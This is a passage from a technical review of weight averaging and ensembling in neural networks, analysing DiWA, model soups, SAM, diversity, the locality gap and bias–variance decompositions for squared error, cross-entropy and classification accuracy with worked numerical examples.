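Ramé and colleagues' explanation is that SAM makes models more alike. The ratio-error between checkpoints was much lower along a SAM run than along an ordinary one. Averaging then has less disagreement to remove, which can outweigh the improvement in each member. They also applied SAM to the separate runs of DiWA, with these results on art:

| Model | Ordinary training | SAM |
|---|---|---|
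| Single model | 62.9% | 63.5% |
| Average of selected runs out of 20 | 66.7% | 65.4% |
| Average of all 20 runs | 67.3% | 66.7% |
| Average of all 60 runs | 67.7% | 67.4% |

The case against flatness has two weak points. First, about two thirds of the accuracy SWAD lost on DomainBed when SAM was added came from one dataset, TerraIncognita, where accuracy fell from 50.0% to 45.3%. SAM also made single models worse on that dataset (43.3%, against 46.1%), so reduced diversity may not be the main cause. Second, if SAM's members are individually better but more alike, SAM's disadvantage should grow with the number of members under the four-term formula, but in the table it shrinks from 0.6 points with 20 runs to 0.3 with 60. Both differences are small, so the change could be noise.

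The best defence of the flatness explanation is that these experiments tested flatness only at a small scale. Ramé and colleagues measured it by the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature of the loss in all directions at a single point. SAM also optimises for flatness only within a small radius, at most 0.05 in their experiments. A solution can be flat at that scale and still lie near the edge of a low-error region. The average of several distant solutions may lie closer to the middle, as Izmailov and colleagues proposed, and a measurement at one point would not detect the difference.

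The two explanations also overlap more than the dispute suggests. Suppose the network's output is approximately linear in its weights over the region that contains the members, and let $H$ be the Hessian of the squared error on the target. With $\Delta_m=\theta_m-\theta_{\mathrm{WA}}$ as before,

$$\frac1M\sum_m\mathcal E_T(\theta_m)-\mathcal E_T(\theta_{\mathrm{WA}})=\frac1{2M}\sum_m\Delta_m^{\top}H\,\Delta_m=\frac1M\sum_m\mathbb E\big[(f_m-f_{\mathrm{ENS}})^2\big].$$

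The left side is the gain from averaging. The middle expression is the curvature of the loss along the directions in which the members differ, multiplied by their squared distances from the mean. The right side is the ambiguity, which is how much the members disagree. The curvature term and the ambiguity therefore measure the same quantity. If the loss is flat between the members, they make nearly the same predictions and averaging gains little. So the fact that SAM reduces diversity does not by itself favour either explanation. The SAM results do count against the simpler claim that a flatter solution is always more accurate on the target.

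### When more diversity makes the average worse

Methods that reduce covariance may increase the other parts of the error. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, using ensembles that average predictions rather than weights. They trained 574 groups of classifiers, most of them with four members, and added a term to the training loss that either rewarded or penalised disagreement. Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of 86 groups of small networks. With large networks, it worsened 61% of 134 groups and made no significant difference to another 29%. The pattern held on CIFAR-10.1, a test set from a slightly different distribution than the training data.

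On ImageNet, three ResNet-18 networks had a combined accuracy of 71.5% with ordinary training. A moderate reward for disagreement reduced this to 71.1%, and a strong one to 70.2%.

Abe and colleagues' explanation is that large networks are already confident and correct on most inputs, and the reward makes them disagree on those inputs too. Suppose the correct class should get a probability of 1 and two members each give it 0.95. The squared error of their average is 0.0025. If training pushes them apart to 1.00 and 0.80, the average is 0.90 and the squared error rises to 0.01. Neither member can go above 1 to make up for the other. Regression has no such limit, so predictions of 1.10 and 0.90 would average to the right answer. Abe and colleagues found that large regression networks could benefit from a reward for disagreement.

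This is consistent with the decomposition, which also holds for squared error on probabilities. The reward raised the members' ambiguity but also their mean error. Lemma 3 does not imply that a more diverse group is better than a less diverse one with more accurate members.

Abe and colleagues also built 1,477 groups from existing networks with different architectures. Among groups whose members were equally good, those that mixed architectures did slightly better than those with only one, as the formula would suggest. But the best groups overall had the strongest members, which disagreed very little. This was also true on shifted test sets, so averaging networks may help less as the networks get better.

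DiWA avoids the worst of this problem because it does not reward disagreement during training. Its runs differ only in ordinary choices, within a range of settings that all give good models. When Ramé and colleagues drew settings from a much wider range, the models became more diverse, but the accuracy on art from averaging 20 models' predictions fell from 66.1% to 64.3%. Averaging predictions does not require compatible weights, so accuracy probably fell because the individual models were worse.

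Recent work on language models also suggests that useful diversity is hard to create on purpose. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* describes experiments with groups of small language models trained on simple stories and tested on Simple English Wikipedia. Groups that differed only in their random starting weights had a cross-entropy loss of 7.68 (lower is better). Four kinds of training aimed at diversity gave losses between 7.65 and 7.72, all within about two error margins of that baseline:

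- penalising similarity between the models' internal features
- rewarding different predictions
- giving more weight to words that earlier models predicted badly
- giving more weight to words about which earlier models were uncertain

The penalty on similar features did help with images. It raised accuracy from 29.8% to 35.7% for a linear CIFAR-100 classifier trained on the combined features of networks trained on ImageNet. In the language models, it made the features less similar, but the gradients of the prediction loss stayed as similar as before. According to the thesis, this suggests that the models had learned different internal representations that led to much the same predictions. Different representations alone do not lower the covariance, which depends only on predictions.

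Training the members together can work better. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional Optimisation Perspective on Combining Models in Deep Learning*, trained groups of ten very small networks to minimise the error of their combined prediction instead of each network's own error. These groups were clearly more accurate than groups of independently trained networks on two simple tasks, one of them recognising handwritten digits. Joint training can even make covariance negative, because one member can learn to correct another, which independent runs with shared causes of error cannot do. But the networks were deliberately too small to solve the tasks alone, and Abe and colleagues also found that encouraging diversity helps in that situation.

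Wang and colleagues' experiments with a larger model, Llama-3-8B, support the simpler approach of averaging independent runs. The researchers fine-tuned the model eight times on commonsense questions, each time training only a small set of added weights called an adapter. Averaging the eight adapters' changes to the model's weights raised accuracy from 85.0% to 87.0%. Training eight adapters jointly reached 89.1% to 89.3%, but that method averages predictions, so each use takes eight times as much computation. The training and test questions came from the same collection of tasks, so the results don't show how well either method works under distribution shift.

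### Diversity from different training histories

In *Model Ratatouille* (2022), Ramé, Ahuja and colleagues sought diversity by fine-tuning several copies of one pretrained model, each on a different auxiliary task. They then fine-tuned every copy on the task of interest and averaged the weights. The members therefore begin the final fine-tuning from different weights, rather than from the same weights as in DiWA, which removes one shared cause of error. The copies still descend from one pretrained model, which helps keep their weights compatible.

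The method improved on DiWA's results on DomainBed. It can also reuse models that others have already fine-tuned and published, so the extra diversity can come without extra training. But errors from the original pretraining can persist in all the fine-tuned models.

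## Locality: when averaged weights behave like averaged predictions

Bias, variance and covariance describe averaged predictions, so the locality term is the only part of the decomposition specific to averaged weights. For two models, an exact expression can replace the $O(\bar\Delta^2)$ term, and this expression implies that averaging weights instead of predictions can either lower or raise the error.

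### The exact gap for two models

Take one input $x$ and let $g(t)=f(x,(1-t)\theta_0+t\theta_1)$ be the network's output as its weights move in a straight line from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$. The weight-averaged network outputs $g(\alpha)$, a point on this curve. The averaged prediction, $(1-\alpha)g(0)+\alpha g(1)$, lies on the chord that joins the two ends of the curve. The gap is therefore the distance between the curve and its chord, which depends on how much the curve bends. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, a follow-up to their 2021 work on zero-shot models, derive it exactly:

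$$f_{\mathrm{WA}}(x)-f_{\mathrm{ENS}}(x)=-\int_0^1 w_\alpha(t)\,g''(t)\,dt,\qquad w_\alpha(t)=\min\{(1-\alpha)t,\ \alpha(1-t)\}.$$

Here $g''(t)=\delta^\top\nabla^2_\theta f\,\delta$, with $\delta=\theta_1-\theta_0$, is the curvature of the output along the line. The function $w_\alpha$ is shaped like a tent. It is zero at both ends and highest at $t=\alpha$, so the curvature near the averaged network counts most. The area under the tent is $\alpha(1-\alpha)/2$, so if the curvature is roughly constant,

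$$f_{\mathrm{WA}}(x)-f_{\mathrm{ENS}}(x)\approx-\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}2\,g''.$$

Suppose two models score a picture of a lemon 0.4 and 0.6 for "lemon", and the correct score is 1. Their mean prediction is 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25. If the curvature is $-0.8$, the weight-averaged network scores $0.5+0.1=0.6$, with a squared error of 0.16. If the curvature is $+0.8$, it scores 0.4, with a squared error of 0.36. The two models' predictions and the distance between their weights can be the same in both cases.

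Unequal shares make the gap smaller. The factor $\alpha(1-\alpha)/2$ is 0.125 at the midpoint and 0.045 at $\alpha=0.1$.

Adding members does not make the gap disappear. If the members' weights are independent draws with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the curvature of $f$ is about the same throughout the region, the expected gap is

$$-\frac{M-1}{2M}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\nabla^2_\theta f\;\Sigma\big).$$

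This shift doubles as the number of members grows from two to infinity. Averaging removes variance because deviations in different runs cancel, but the shift has the same expected value in every repetition of the experiment, so it acts like a bias.

### What the order notation hides

The constant in $O(\Delta^2)$ depends on the curvature of the network, so we cannot tell from distance alone whether two sets of weights are close enough.

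Distance is also partly arbitrary. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying such a unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged. The toy network $f(x;a,b)=b\cdot a\cdot x$ has the same property. Its members $(2,\,1)$ and $(1,\,1.5)$ had a gap of $0.125x$. Rescaling both gives $(20,\,0.1)$ and $(10,\,0.15)$, which compute the same functions. Their squared distance from the mean is about 80 times as large, but the gap is still $0.125x$.

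Rescaling only one member does change the weight-averaged model. The pair $(2,\,1)$ and $(10,\,0.15)$ still has a mean prediction of $1.75x$, but the mean weights now give $3.45x$. So whether two models can be averaged depends on how their weights represent their functions, not only on the functions themselves. Fine-tuning from one checkpoint helps because all members begin with the same representation.

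The Taylor expansion behind Lemma 1 also needs a smooth function, and ReLU networks are not smooth. Consider a network with one adjustable threshold, $f(x)=\max(0,\,x-b)$, and two members with $b=-0.1$ and $b=0.1$. At $x=0$ their outputs are 0.1 and 0, which average 0.05, while the network with the mean threshold outputs 0, a gap of 0.05. Halving the distance between the members halves this gap, whereas under Lemma 1 it would fall to a quarter. But the gap exists only for inputs between the two thresholds, and halving the distance also halves the number of those inputs, so the average gap over many inputs still shrinks with the square of the distance.

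### From outputs to loss

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. They get probabilities from their scores with the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides by the total. Wortsman and colleagues compare the expected cross-entropy of the two kinds of average:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{WA}}-\mathcal L_{\mathrm{ENS}}\approx\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}2\Big(-\frac{d^2\mathcal L_{\mathrm{WA}}}{d\alpha^2}+\beta^2\,\mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{Var}_{Y}\big[\Delta f_Y(x)\big]\Big).$$

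A negative result favours averaging weights. $\Delta f_Y(x)$ is the difference between the two models' scores for class $Y$, and the variance is taken over classes drawn with the probabilities the weight-averaged network assigns. The factor $\beta$ multiplies all scores before the softmax to make the network more or less confident.

The first part is the curvature of the loss along the line, and it favours averaging weights if the loss is bowl-shaped. The variance is never negative, so it always favours averaging predictions. It is small if the two models give similar scores or if the weight-averaged network is confident, because the network then puts nearly all the probability on one class.

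For example, with two classes, $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=1$, the second model's scores might be 1 higher than the first's for one class and 1 lower for the other. If the averaged network gives one class a probability $p$, the variance is $4p(1-p)$. Suppose the curvature of the loss is 0.6. When $p=0.5$, the variance is 1, and averaging predictions gives a loss 0.05 lower than averaging weights. When $p=0.95$, the variance is only 0.19, and averaging weights gives the lower loss by about 0.05.

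A loss that is convex in the weights is therefore not enough to make averaged weights better than averaged predictions. Cross-entropy is convex in the scores, so when a network's scores are linear in its weights, the loss is convex in the weights too. But averaging the weights then gives the same scores as averaging the scores directly, so the two parts of the formula cancel. In other networks, the remaining term is the curvature of the scores multiplied by the slope of the loss.

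The gain over the members depends only on the curvature of the loss, as in the discussion of flatness. Applying the curve-and-chord argument to the loss gives a gain of about $\alpha(1-\alpha)/2$ times that curvature, even if the outputs are not linear in the weights.

Wortsman and colleagues tested the formula on 21 pairs of CLIP models, at eleven mixing weights each, on ImageNet and five shifted test sets. They varied the learning rate, data augmentation and random seed, and some pairs combined a fine-tuned model with its starting point. When they left out the highest learning rate, the formula's predictions correlated strongly with the true differences in loss and error rate, and usually had the same sign as the true difference in loss. Models trained at the highest rate had moved far from their starting point, where the approximation is not expected to hold. The error-rate predictions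 were also much worse when they did not adjust $\beta$ for each averaged network.

### Linear mode connectivity in place of closeness

Reducing the locality term tends to increase the covariance term, because members with similar weights tend to make similar predictions. Ramé and colleagues resolve this by relaxing the locality requirement. They think the locality term mainly serves to prevent very large errors in the averaged network, so they require only that the members be linearly mode connected.

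Starting two networks from the same random weights does not guarantee that their average will be accurate. Wortsman and colleagues summarise earlier work in which two networks trained this way on MNIST's handwritten digits could be averaged without losing accuracy. On ImageNet, the average of two networks with the same starting weights and settings but a different order of training examples was no better than random guessing. The average kept its accuracy if the networks shared the first part of their training. Fine-tuning from one pretrained model meets that condition, because pretraining is the shared part.

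Linear mode connectivity does not imply Lemma 1's conclusion that the averaged network's output is close to the mean of its members' predictions. It implies only that the averaged network's error is about the same as its members', which rules out a large increase in error but gives no reason to expect the gain from lower variance.

On the source, the difference between the two conditions may not matter much. If the members and the weight-averaged network all have a mean squared error of at most $\epsilon$, so does the averaged prediction, and then

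$$\mathbb E\big[(f_{\mathrm{WA}}-f_{\mathrm{ENS}})^2\big]\le4\epsilon.$$

Two functions that are both close to the right answer must be close to each other. If both have error $\epsilon=0.01$, the typical gap between them is at most 0.2. Under distribution shift, an error of $\epsilon=0.16$ is plausible, and the limit rises to 0.8, which barely constrains scores between 0 and 1. The bound is therefore weakest on the target distribution, where the decomposition requires it.

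With more than two members, low error along the line between every pair does not ensure low error at the mean of them all. The mean of three members, for example, is the centre of a triangle, which lies on none of its sides. A loss equal to the product of the three mixing coefficients is zero along every side but positive at the centre.

The close match between averaged weights and averaged predictions on the target has been observed but not proven. Ramé and colleagues compared the two on OfficeHome with groups of two to nine models and found similar accuracies, with averaged weights slightly but consistently ahead. The two methods can still differ in calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. When Wortsman and colleagues combined 20 models that differed only in their random seeds, averaging predictions improved calibration but averaging weights did not.

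Whether two models are connected also depends on the test data. Hess and colleagues' two copies appear connected when the line between them is tested on ordinary pictures, but accuracy falls steeply along it on pictures with patches. So when models rely on different cues, source validation data may not reveal where averaging their weights changes their behaviour.

### A stress test on OfficeHome

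Ramé and colleagues also averaged the weights of the OfficeHome runs that had separate last layers or a wider range of settings, to see what happens when members are less compatible. All the runs still shared a pretrained encoder. The wider range included learning rates from 0.00001 to about 0.0003, while the narrower range had only three values, up to 0.00005.

| Last layer at the start | Settings | Averaged weights, 20 runs | Averaged predictions, 20 runs | Averaged weights, 60 runs | Averaged predictions, 60 runs |
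|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Mild | 67.3% | 66.1% | 67.7% | 66.5% |
| Different | Mild | 65.0% | 67.5% | 65.9% | 68.5% |
| Shared | Extreme | 56.6% | 64.3% | 59.5% | 64.7% |

With different last layers, averaged weights went from 1.2 points ahead of averaged predictions to 2.5 points behind, though their 65.0% was still above a single model's 62.9%. The drop occurred even though the scores are linear in the last layer's weights, because the encoder also changes during fine-tuning and adapts to its particular last layer. As in the toy network, the gap depends on the product of the differences in the two layers.

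Extreme settings did more harm, lowering the accuracy of averaged predictions by 1.8 points and that of averaged weights by 10.7 points. The 1.8-point drop is a rough estimate of how much the members themselves had deteriorated, so about 9 points of the larger drop can be attributed to incompatible weights.

Under extreme settings, averaged weights gained 2.9 points when the number of runs increased from 20 to 60, although the extra data splits may have helped. The lack of a decline fits the formula, in which the expected gap already reaches 95% of its limit with 20 runs.

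Both groups found the same pattern with learning rates. In Ramé and colleagues' experiments on pairs of models, a larger difference in learning rates made the models more diverse, but averaging their weights then worked less well than averaging their predictions. Wortsman and colleagues found that for pairs trained at low rates, the two methods were about equally accurate, but less accurate than at moderate rates, where both did well. At high rates, averaging predictions was more accurate than averaging weights, but less accurate than either method at moderate rates.

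### How different the weights can be

The direction in which fine-tuning moves the weights matters as well as the distance. Wortsman and colleagues measured the angle between the paths from a pretrained model to two fine-tuned models. The closer this angle was to 90 degrees, the more the averaged network's accuracy tended to exceed the mean accuracy of the two models.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues' 2026 results seem to contradict this, since the pairs that improved were those whose weights had moved in similar directions. But one finding is about improvement over the mean of two models, and the other is about improvement over the better model, which is harder to achieve, especially if one model is poor. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also used models fine-tuned by other people, so their pairs probably differed more in training method. Among models trained in similar ways, more difference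 may help until the weights become incompatible.

Language models give an example of weights beyond that limit. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned the text model T5-large 32 times to judge whether sentences are grammatical, with learning rates that differed by up to a factor of 1,000. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the best run scored 61.7 and the average of all 32 scored 0. An average of runs selected by validation accuracy scored 62.7. Some of the 32 runs were probably poor individually, so incompatible weights may not be the only cause of the zero score. In any case, starting from the same pretrained model was not enough to make the average of all 32 runs work.

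In *On Defining Neural Averaging*, Lee and Ngo (2025) ignore the members' outputs and treat each member's weights $\xi$ as a training example with loss $\tfrac12\|\theta-\xi\|^2$, up to a constant. Gradient descent with step sizes $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13$ and so on then gives exactly the mean of the weights. They argue that this mean should work well if the members come from one region where the loss is roughly a quadratic bowl, and poorly if they come from separate regions. If extreme weights are common enough, the mean can also vary without limit between sets of members.

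Their remedy is to replace plain gradient descent with adaptive methods such as Adam, which adjust the size of each step based on earlier steps. They report better accuracy than plain averaging, especially on unfamiliar data. But the theory does not explain why the resulting model should classify well, because its loss measures only distances between weights, and rescaling a ReLU network can change those distances without changing its predictions.

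### When averaged weights do better

If locality were purely a source of error, averaged weights could at best equal averaged predictions. They often do better under distribution shift:

| Models | Test data | Averaged weights | Averaged predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 fine-tuned CLIP models, all used | ImageNet | 79.97% | 81.19% |
| 72 fine-tuned CLIP models, all used | Five shifted sets | 51.45% | 50.77% |
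| Selected from 58 fine-tuned ViT-G models | ImageNet | 90.94% | 90.93% |
| Selected from 58 fine-tuned ViT-G models | Five shifted sets | 85.02% | 84.33% |

These results are from Wortsman and colleagues, who used a CLIP model and ViT-G, a much larger image model. For ViT-G, they selected the members separately for the weight average and the prediction average, so the two may contain different models. For both CLIP and ViT-G, averaged weights compare better with averaged predictions on the shifted sets than on ImageNet.

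The formula for the loss allows this outcome but does not predict it. Networks tend to be less confident on unfamiliar data, which increases the part of the formula that favours averaged predictions. For this outcome to occur, the loss must curve more strongly along the line on the shifted sets, and the formula does not explain why it would.

Lin and colleagues propose a reason based on the features that the members share. In their model, an encoder selects features and a classifier uses them. Suppose only one of two members has learned a feature, so that the feature has strength 1 in that member's encoder and classifier and strength 0 in the other's. Averaging predictions halves the feature's influence. Averaging weights halves it in the encoder and again in the classifier, which leaves a quarter. A feature that both members have learned keeps its full influence either way. This is the same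 gap as in the toy network with weights $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$, but here it is useful because it favours features that both members have learned.

The same argument extends to more members. If $k$ out of $M$ members have learned a feature, its influence is $k/M$ in the averaged prediction and $(k/M)^2$ in the weight-averaged network. With 20 members, a feature that only one of them has learned keeps 5% of its influence when predictions are averaged and 0.25% when weights are averaged. Averaging weights should therefore suppress what a single run has learned by memorising wrong labels more than averaging predictions does, provided other runs have not memorised the same thing. It should also suppress a useful feature that only one run has found.

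In Lin and colleagues' simulations, the advantage depended on which features the models shared. In one case, two models each used five invariant and 20 spurious features, and shared four of the invariant features but only one of the spurious ones. Each model alone was about 94% accurate. Averaging their predictions raised accuracy to 98.9%, and averaging their weights raised it to 99.9%.

The condition for such an advantage is stricter than they state. Let each model use $n_v$ invariant and $n_s$ spurious features, and let $\rho_v$ and $\rho_s$ be the fractions of these that the other model also uses. As before, $p$ is the probability that a spurious feature votes at random on the target. Their accuracy formulas imply that, if the overlaps are small, averaging weights wins when

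$$\frac{\rho_v}{\rho_s}>3+2(1-p)\frac{n_s}{n_v}.$$

With $p=0.9$ and twice as many spurious features as invariant ones, the threshold is 3.4, so sharing slightly more of the invariant features is not enough. The threshold printed by Lin and colleagues, $3(1-p)n_s/n_v$, would be 0.6 here, but it does not follow from their formulas.

They conjecture that real models meet the condition because most models learn the few invariant features, while each learns a different small selection of the very many spurious ones. Simplicity bias is a reason to doubt this, because it would make runs share spurious features too.

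Their test on real images compared weight averaging with prediction averaging for the original CLIP model and a version fine-tuned on ImageNet. Averaging weights was better on the shifted versions of ImageNet, where both models should have learned the relevant invariant features. It was no better on four datasets, one each of scenes, cars, textures and food, for which fine-tuning on ImageNet teaches few useful features. These results agree with the conjecture, but nobody measured which features the models shared, and the two groups of test sets differ in many other ways.

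## From squared error to classification accuracy

The four-term formula describes squared error on noise-free labels, but most experiments report accuracy, the share of inputs for which the correct class gets the highest score. Averaging can change accuracy a lot and squared error only a little, or improve one while making the other worse.

### Two wrong models with a correct average

Lin and colleagues give an example with three classes. In the training pictures, dogs are black and stand on a floor, cows are dotted and stand on grass, and camels are brown and stand on sand. The test picture is of a brown dog on grass. One model relies on shape and background, and its scores for dog, cow and camel are (0.4, 0.6, 0). The other relies on shape and fur, and its scores are (0.4, 0, 0.6). Both models misclassify the picture, but their mean scores are (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), so averaging their predictions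 gives the correct class, dog.

Summed over all classes, the squared error is $0.6^2+0.6^2=0.72$ for each model and $0.6^2+0.3^2+0.3^2=0.54$ for the average. Averaging thus reduces the squared error by a quarter and raises accuracy from 0 to 100%.

Suppose these two models are the only possible results of training and are equally likely. The squared bias is then 0.54 and the variance 0.18, so three quarters of the error is bias. Averaging many runs would not reduce the bias, but it would still classify the picture correctly. Even with a large bias, misclassifications remain after averaging only if the mean prediction gives some wrong class the highest score.

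In the reverse case, the scores are the same but the correct answer is "cow". The first model is now right and the second wrong, so their mean accuracy is 50%. The average still predicts "dog", so its accuracy is 0%. But squared error improves from a mean of 0.92 for the two models to 0.74 for the average. The improvement is 0.18 in both cases because it equals the ambiguity, which does not depend on the correct answer.

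If every member classifies a picture correctly, averaging their predictions also gives the correct class, because a class with the highest score in every member also has the highest mean score. By the same argument, if there are only two classes and every member is wrong, the average is wrong too. Averaging can correct a mistake shared by every member, as it did for the dog, only if there are at least three classes, so that the members can choose different wrong classes.

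Expected squared error puts a lower bound on accuracy. A misclassified input has a squared error of at least 0.5, which occurs when the correct class and one wrong class both score 0.5. The error rate is therefore at most twice the expected squared error. An expected squared error of 0.05 guarantees at least 90% accuracy, but an expected squared error of 0.4 guarantees only 20%, so the bound is of little use on a difficult target, where squared error is high.

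### Pictures that only the average gets right

Lin and colleagues looked for such rescues in real data. They averaged the weights of CLIP and a copy of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet, then tested all three models on ImageNet and five shifted versions of it. On each dataset, the averaged network correctly classified some images that both original models got wrong.

Conversely, the averaged network misclassified about 0.5% of the pictures in each dataset even though both original models got them right. Lin and colleagues say the group that only the averaged network got right is much larger, especially on the shifted sets, but they show its size only in a graph.

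Lin and colleagues' other results give a rough minimum for the share of rescued pictures in two of the datasets. The averaged network beat the better original model by 1.1 points on ImageNet-R and 2.4 on ImageNet-A, and on both datasets the share of rescued pictures minus the share of spoiled ones was larger than that lead. Since 0.5% of pictures were spoiled, the rescued ones must have made up more than about 1.6% of ImageNet-R and 2.9% of ImageNet-A. Among pictures that only one original model got right, the averaged network did worse than the better original, which they attribute to the fine-tuned model's overconfidence.

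Averaging the predictions could not produce the spoiled pictures, so they are direct evidence of the gap between averaging weights and averaging predictions. Lin and colleagues subtract them, assuming that this gap also rescues about as many pictures by chance. This correction is rough because the pictures that both models get wrong differ in number and difficulty from those that both get right. Counting the pictures that averaged predictions rescue would be a cleaner test.

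### A decomposition for cross-entropy

Wood and colleagues show that cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, has an exact decomposition if the ensemble combines its members' predictions with a normalised geometric mean. This mean is the $M$th root of the product of the $M$ members' probabilities for each class, rescaled so that the classes sum to 1. Averaging the members' scores before the softmax gives the same result.

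Let $q_m$ be member $m$'s probabilities, $\bar q$ their normalised geometric mean and $\mathring q$ the same kind of mean over all possible runs. For identically distributed members and correct class $y$,

$$\mathbb E[-\ln\bar q_y]=\underbrace{-\ln\mathring q_y}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E[K(\mathring q\,\|\,q)]}_{\text{variance}}-\underbrace{\mathbb E\Big[\tfrac1M\sum_m K(\bar q\,\|\,q_m)\Big]}_{\text{diversity}}.$$

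Here $K(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_c p_c\ln(p_c/q_c)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far $q$ is from $p$. Diversity lies between zero and the variance and does not depend on the correct answer. It replaces the covariance, which comes from a rule for the variance of sums that does not apply to geometric means. For squared error, the corresponding diversity term is the expected ambiguity.

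Ramé and colleagues mention that their results may extend to other losses. Wood and colleagues' formula gives a way to do this for cross-entropy. Lemma 1 applies to the scores before the softmax, so averaging the networks' weights gives nearly the same scores as averaging their scores. The expected cross-entropy of the weight-averaged network is therefore bias plus variance minus diversity, plus a locality remainder of order $\bar\Delta^2$.

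### Averaging probabilities can change the bias

Many ensembles average the members' probabilities instead. Wood and colleagues show that the cross-entropy of this average, too, is never higher than the members' mean cross-entropy. But the gain is the logarithm of the ratio of the arithmetic to the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct class, so it depends on which class is correct. In the dog example, both models give the correct class a probability of 0.4, and so does their average. Cross-entropy therefore stays at 0.92, while accuracy rises from 0 to 100%.

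Gupta, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembling over Classifiers*, prove that averaging probabilities can either raise or lower the bias, even with independent and identically distributed members. For example, suppose there are two classes and half of all runs give class A a probability of 0.9, while the other half give it 0.5. The arithmetic mean is 0.7 and the normalised geometric mean is 0.75. The cross-entropies are:

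| Correct class | One run: bias | One run: variance | One run: total | Many runs, probabilities averaged | Many runs, scores averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| B | 1.39 | 0.11 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 1.39 |

With many runs, the variance disappears and the remaining error is all bias. Averaging scores leaves the bias unchanged. Averaging probabilities gives a less confident prediction, which raises the bias if the runs lean towards the correct class and lowers it if they lean towards the wrong one.

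Gupta and colleagues tested both methods with wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Averaging probabilities lowered the bias on both datasets, and lowered the variance by much more. Averaging scores reduced variance by a similar amount but left the bias nearly unchanged, so its cross-entropy was higher. The example suggests a reason for this difference. Confident mistakes have a very high cross-entropy, so being less confident may lower the cross-entropy on those images by more than it raises it on the others.

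They also varied the members' hyperparameters on CIFAR-100. These ensembles had lower bias but higher variance than ensembles whose members differed only in their random seeds. DiWA also varies its members' hyperparameters, but the CIFAR-100 experiments averaged probabilities, not weights, and did not test distribution shift.

*Popular Ensemble Methods* (2011) describes similar results from the 1990s, in which bagging (training members on random resamples of the data) sometimes reduced the bias part of classification error as well as the variance. Averaging therefore leaves bias unchanged only for particular losses and ways of averaging.

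### Classification error

Classification error uses 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. This loss has no decomposition like those for squared error and cross-entropy. For ensembles that combine their members by majority vote, Wood and colleagues instead measure each component's effect on the error rate, extending a method that James and Hastie proposed in 1997.

For identically distributed members and one input, the bias effect is 1 if the most common prediction over all possible runs is wrong, and 0 if it is right. The variance effect is a single run's error rate minus the bias effect. The diversity effect is a single run's error rate minus the vote's error rate. By definition, the vote's error rate is the bias effect plus the variance effect minus the diversity effect.

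Suppose there are two classes and three members vote, with independent errors:

| Runs that are correct | Bias effect | Variance effect | Error of one run | Diversity effect | Error of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | +0.40 | 0.40 | +0.048 | 0.352 |
| 40% | 1 | −0.40 | 0.60 | −0.048 | 0.648 |

The members disagree equally often in both rows, but voting helps in the first and hurts in the second. If most runs misclassify an input, variance helps by letting some runs get it right, but voting removes some of these correct predictions. With more than two classes, the correct class can win with less than half of the votes if the wrong votes are spread across the other classes.

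Wood and colleagues prove that, for 0–1 loss, no way of combining members makes the diversity effect independent of the correct answer. For example, the dog and cow cases have the same member predictions and the same average, but averaging raises accuracy in one and lowers it in the other, so the effect can't be calculated from the predictions alone.

Diversity can still predict accuracy well if little else changes. Wood and colleagues trained ensembles of small networks on MNIST and varied only the number of members. The diversity term for cross-entropy accounted for more than 99% of the variation in how much the ensembles improved on their members' error rate. In ensembles of ten decision trees of varying depth, it accounted for only 59%, because the trees' bias and variance changed too.

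### Label noise

Noisy labels add only a constant to the four-term formula. To see why, let $Y$ be the observed label and $y^*(x)$ its expected value. For a network trained without the test labels,

$$\mathbb E[(Y-f(x))^2]=\mathbb E[(Y-y^*(x))^2]+\mathbb E[(y^*(x)-f(x))^2].$$

The cross term vanishes because the noise averages to zero and is independent of the trained network. The first term on the right is the variance of the noise, which is the same for every network. The four-term formula applies to the second term, with bias measured against $y^*$.

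Suppose the labels are 0 and 1 and a quarter of them are flipped at random. The noise adds $0.75\times0.25=0.1875$ to the squared error of every network, averaged or not, so the difference between two networks' errors does not change. Noise also adds a constant to cross-entropy, which is 0.56 here.

Accuracy behaves differently because a classifier that picks the less likely label for a share $e$ of inputs has an error rate of $0.25+0.5e$. Choosing the more likely label 10 percentage points more often therefore raises measured accuracy by only 5 points.

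Noise in the test labels can also be mistaken for bias. Yang and colleagues' estimates of squared bias, for instance, include any label noise. Noise in the training labels, by contrast, changes the networks' bias and variance because it affects what they learn.

### Which conclusions about DiWA survive

Most of the theory also holds for cross-entropy, with small changes. Ignoring the locality term, averaging weights leaves the bias unchanged, reduces the variance and gives an expected loss no higher than a single member's. When members' scores are averaged, adding more members never raises the expected cross-entropy if all groups of the same size have the same joint distribution. But the variance need not fall exactly as $1/M$, and diversity replaces covariance.

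For accuracy, Ramé and colleagues' argument that averaging fails when bias dominates holds if the mean prediction favours a wrong class, as it does on the reversed part of ColoredMNIST, where nearly all runs follow the colour. But when there are many classes and the runs make varied mistakes, as in the dog example, averaging can correct errors that count mostly as bias.

Reducing variance improves accuracy on inputs for which the mean prediction is right, but can reduce it on inputs for which the mean prediction is wrong. Under diversity shift, runs may disagree on more inputs of both kinds, so the decomposition alone does not determine whether averaging will raise accuracy on a given target. It also does not imply that accuracy follows a $1/M$ curve, although DiWA's results on DomainBed came close to one.

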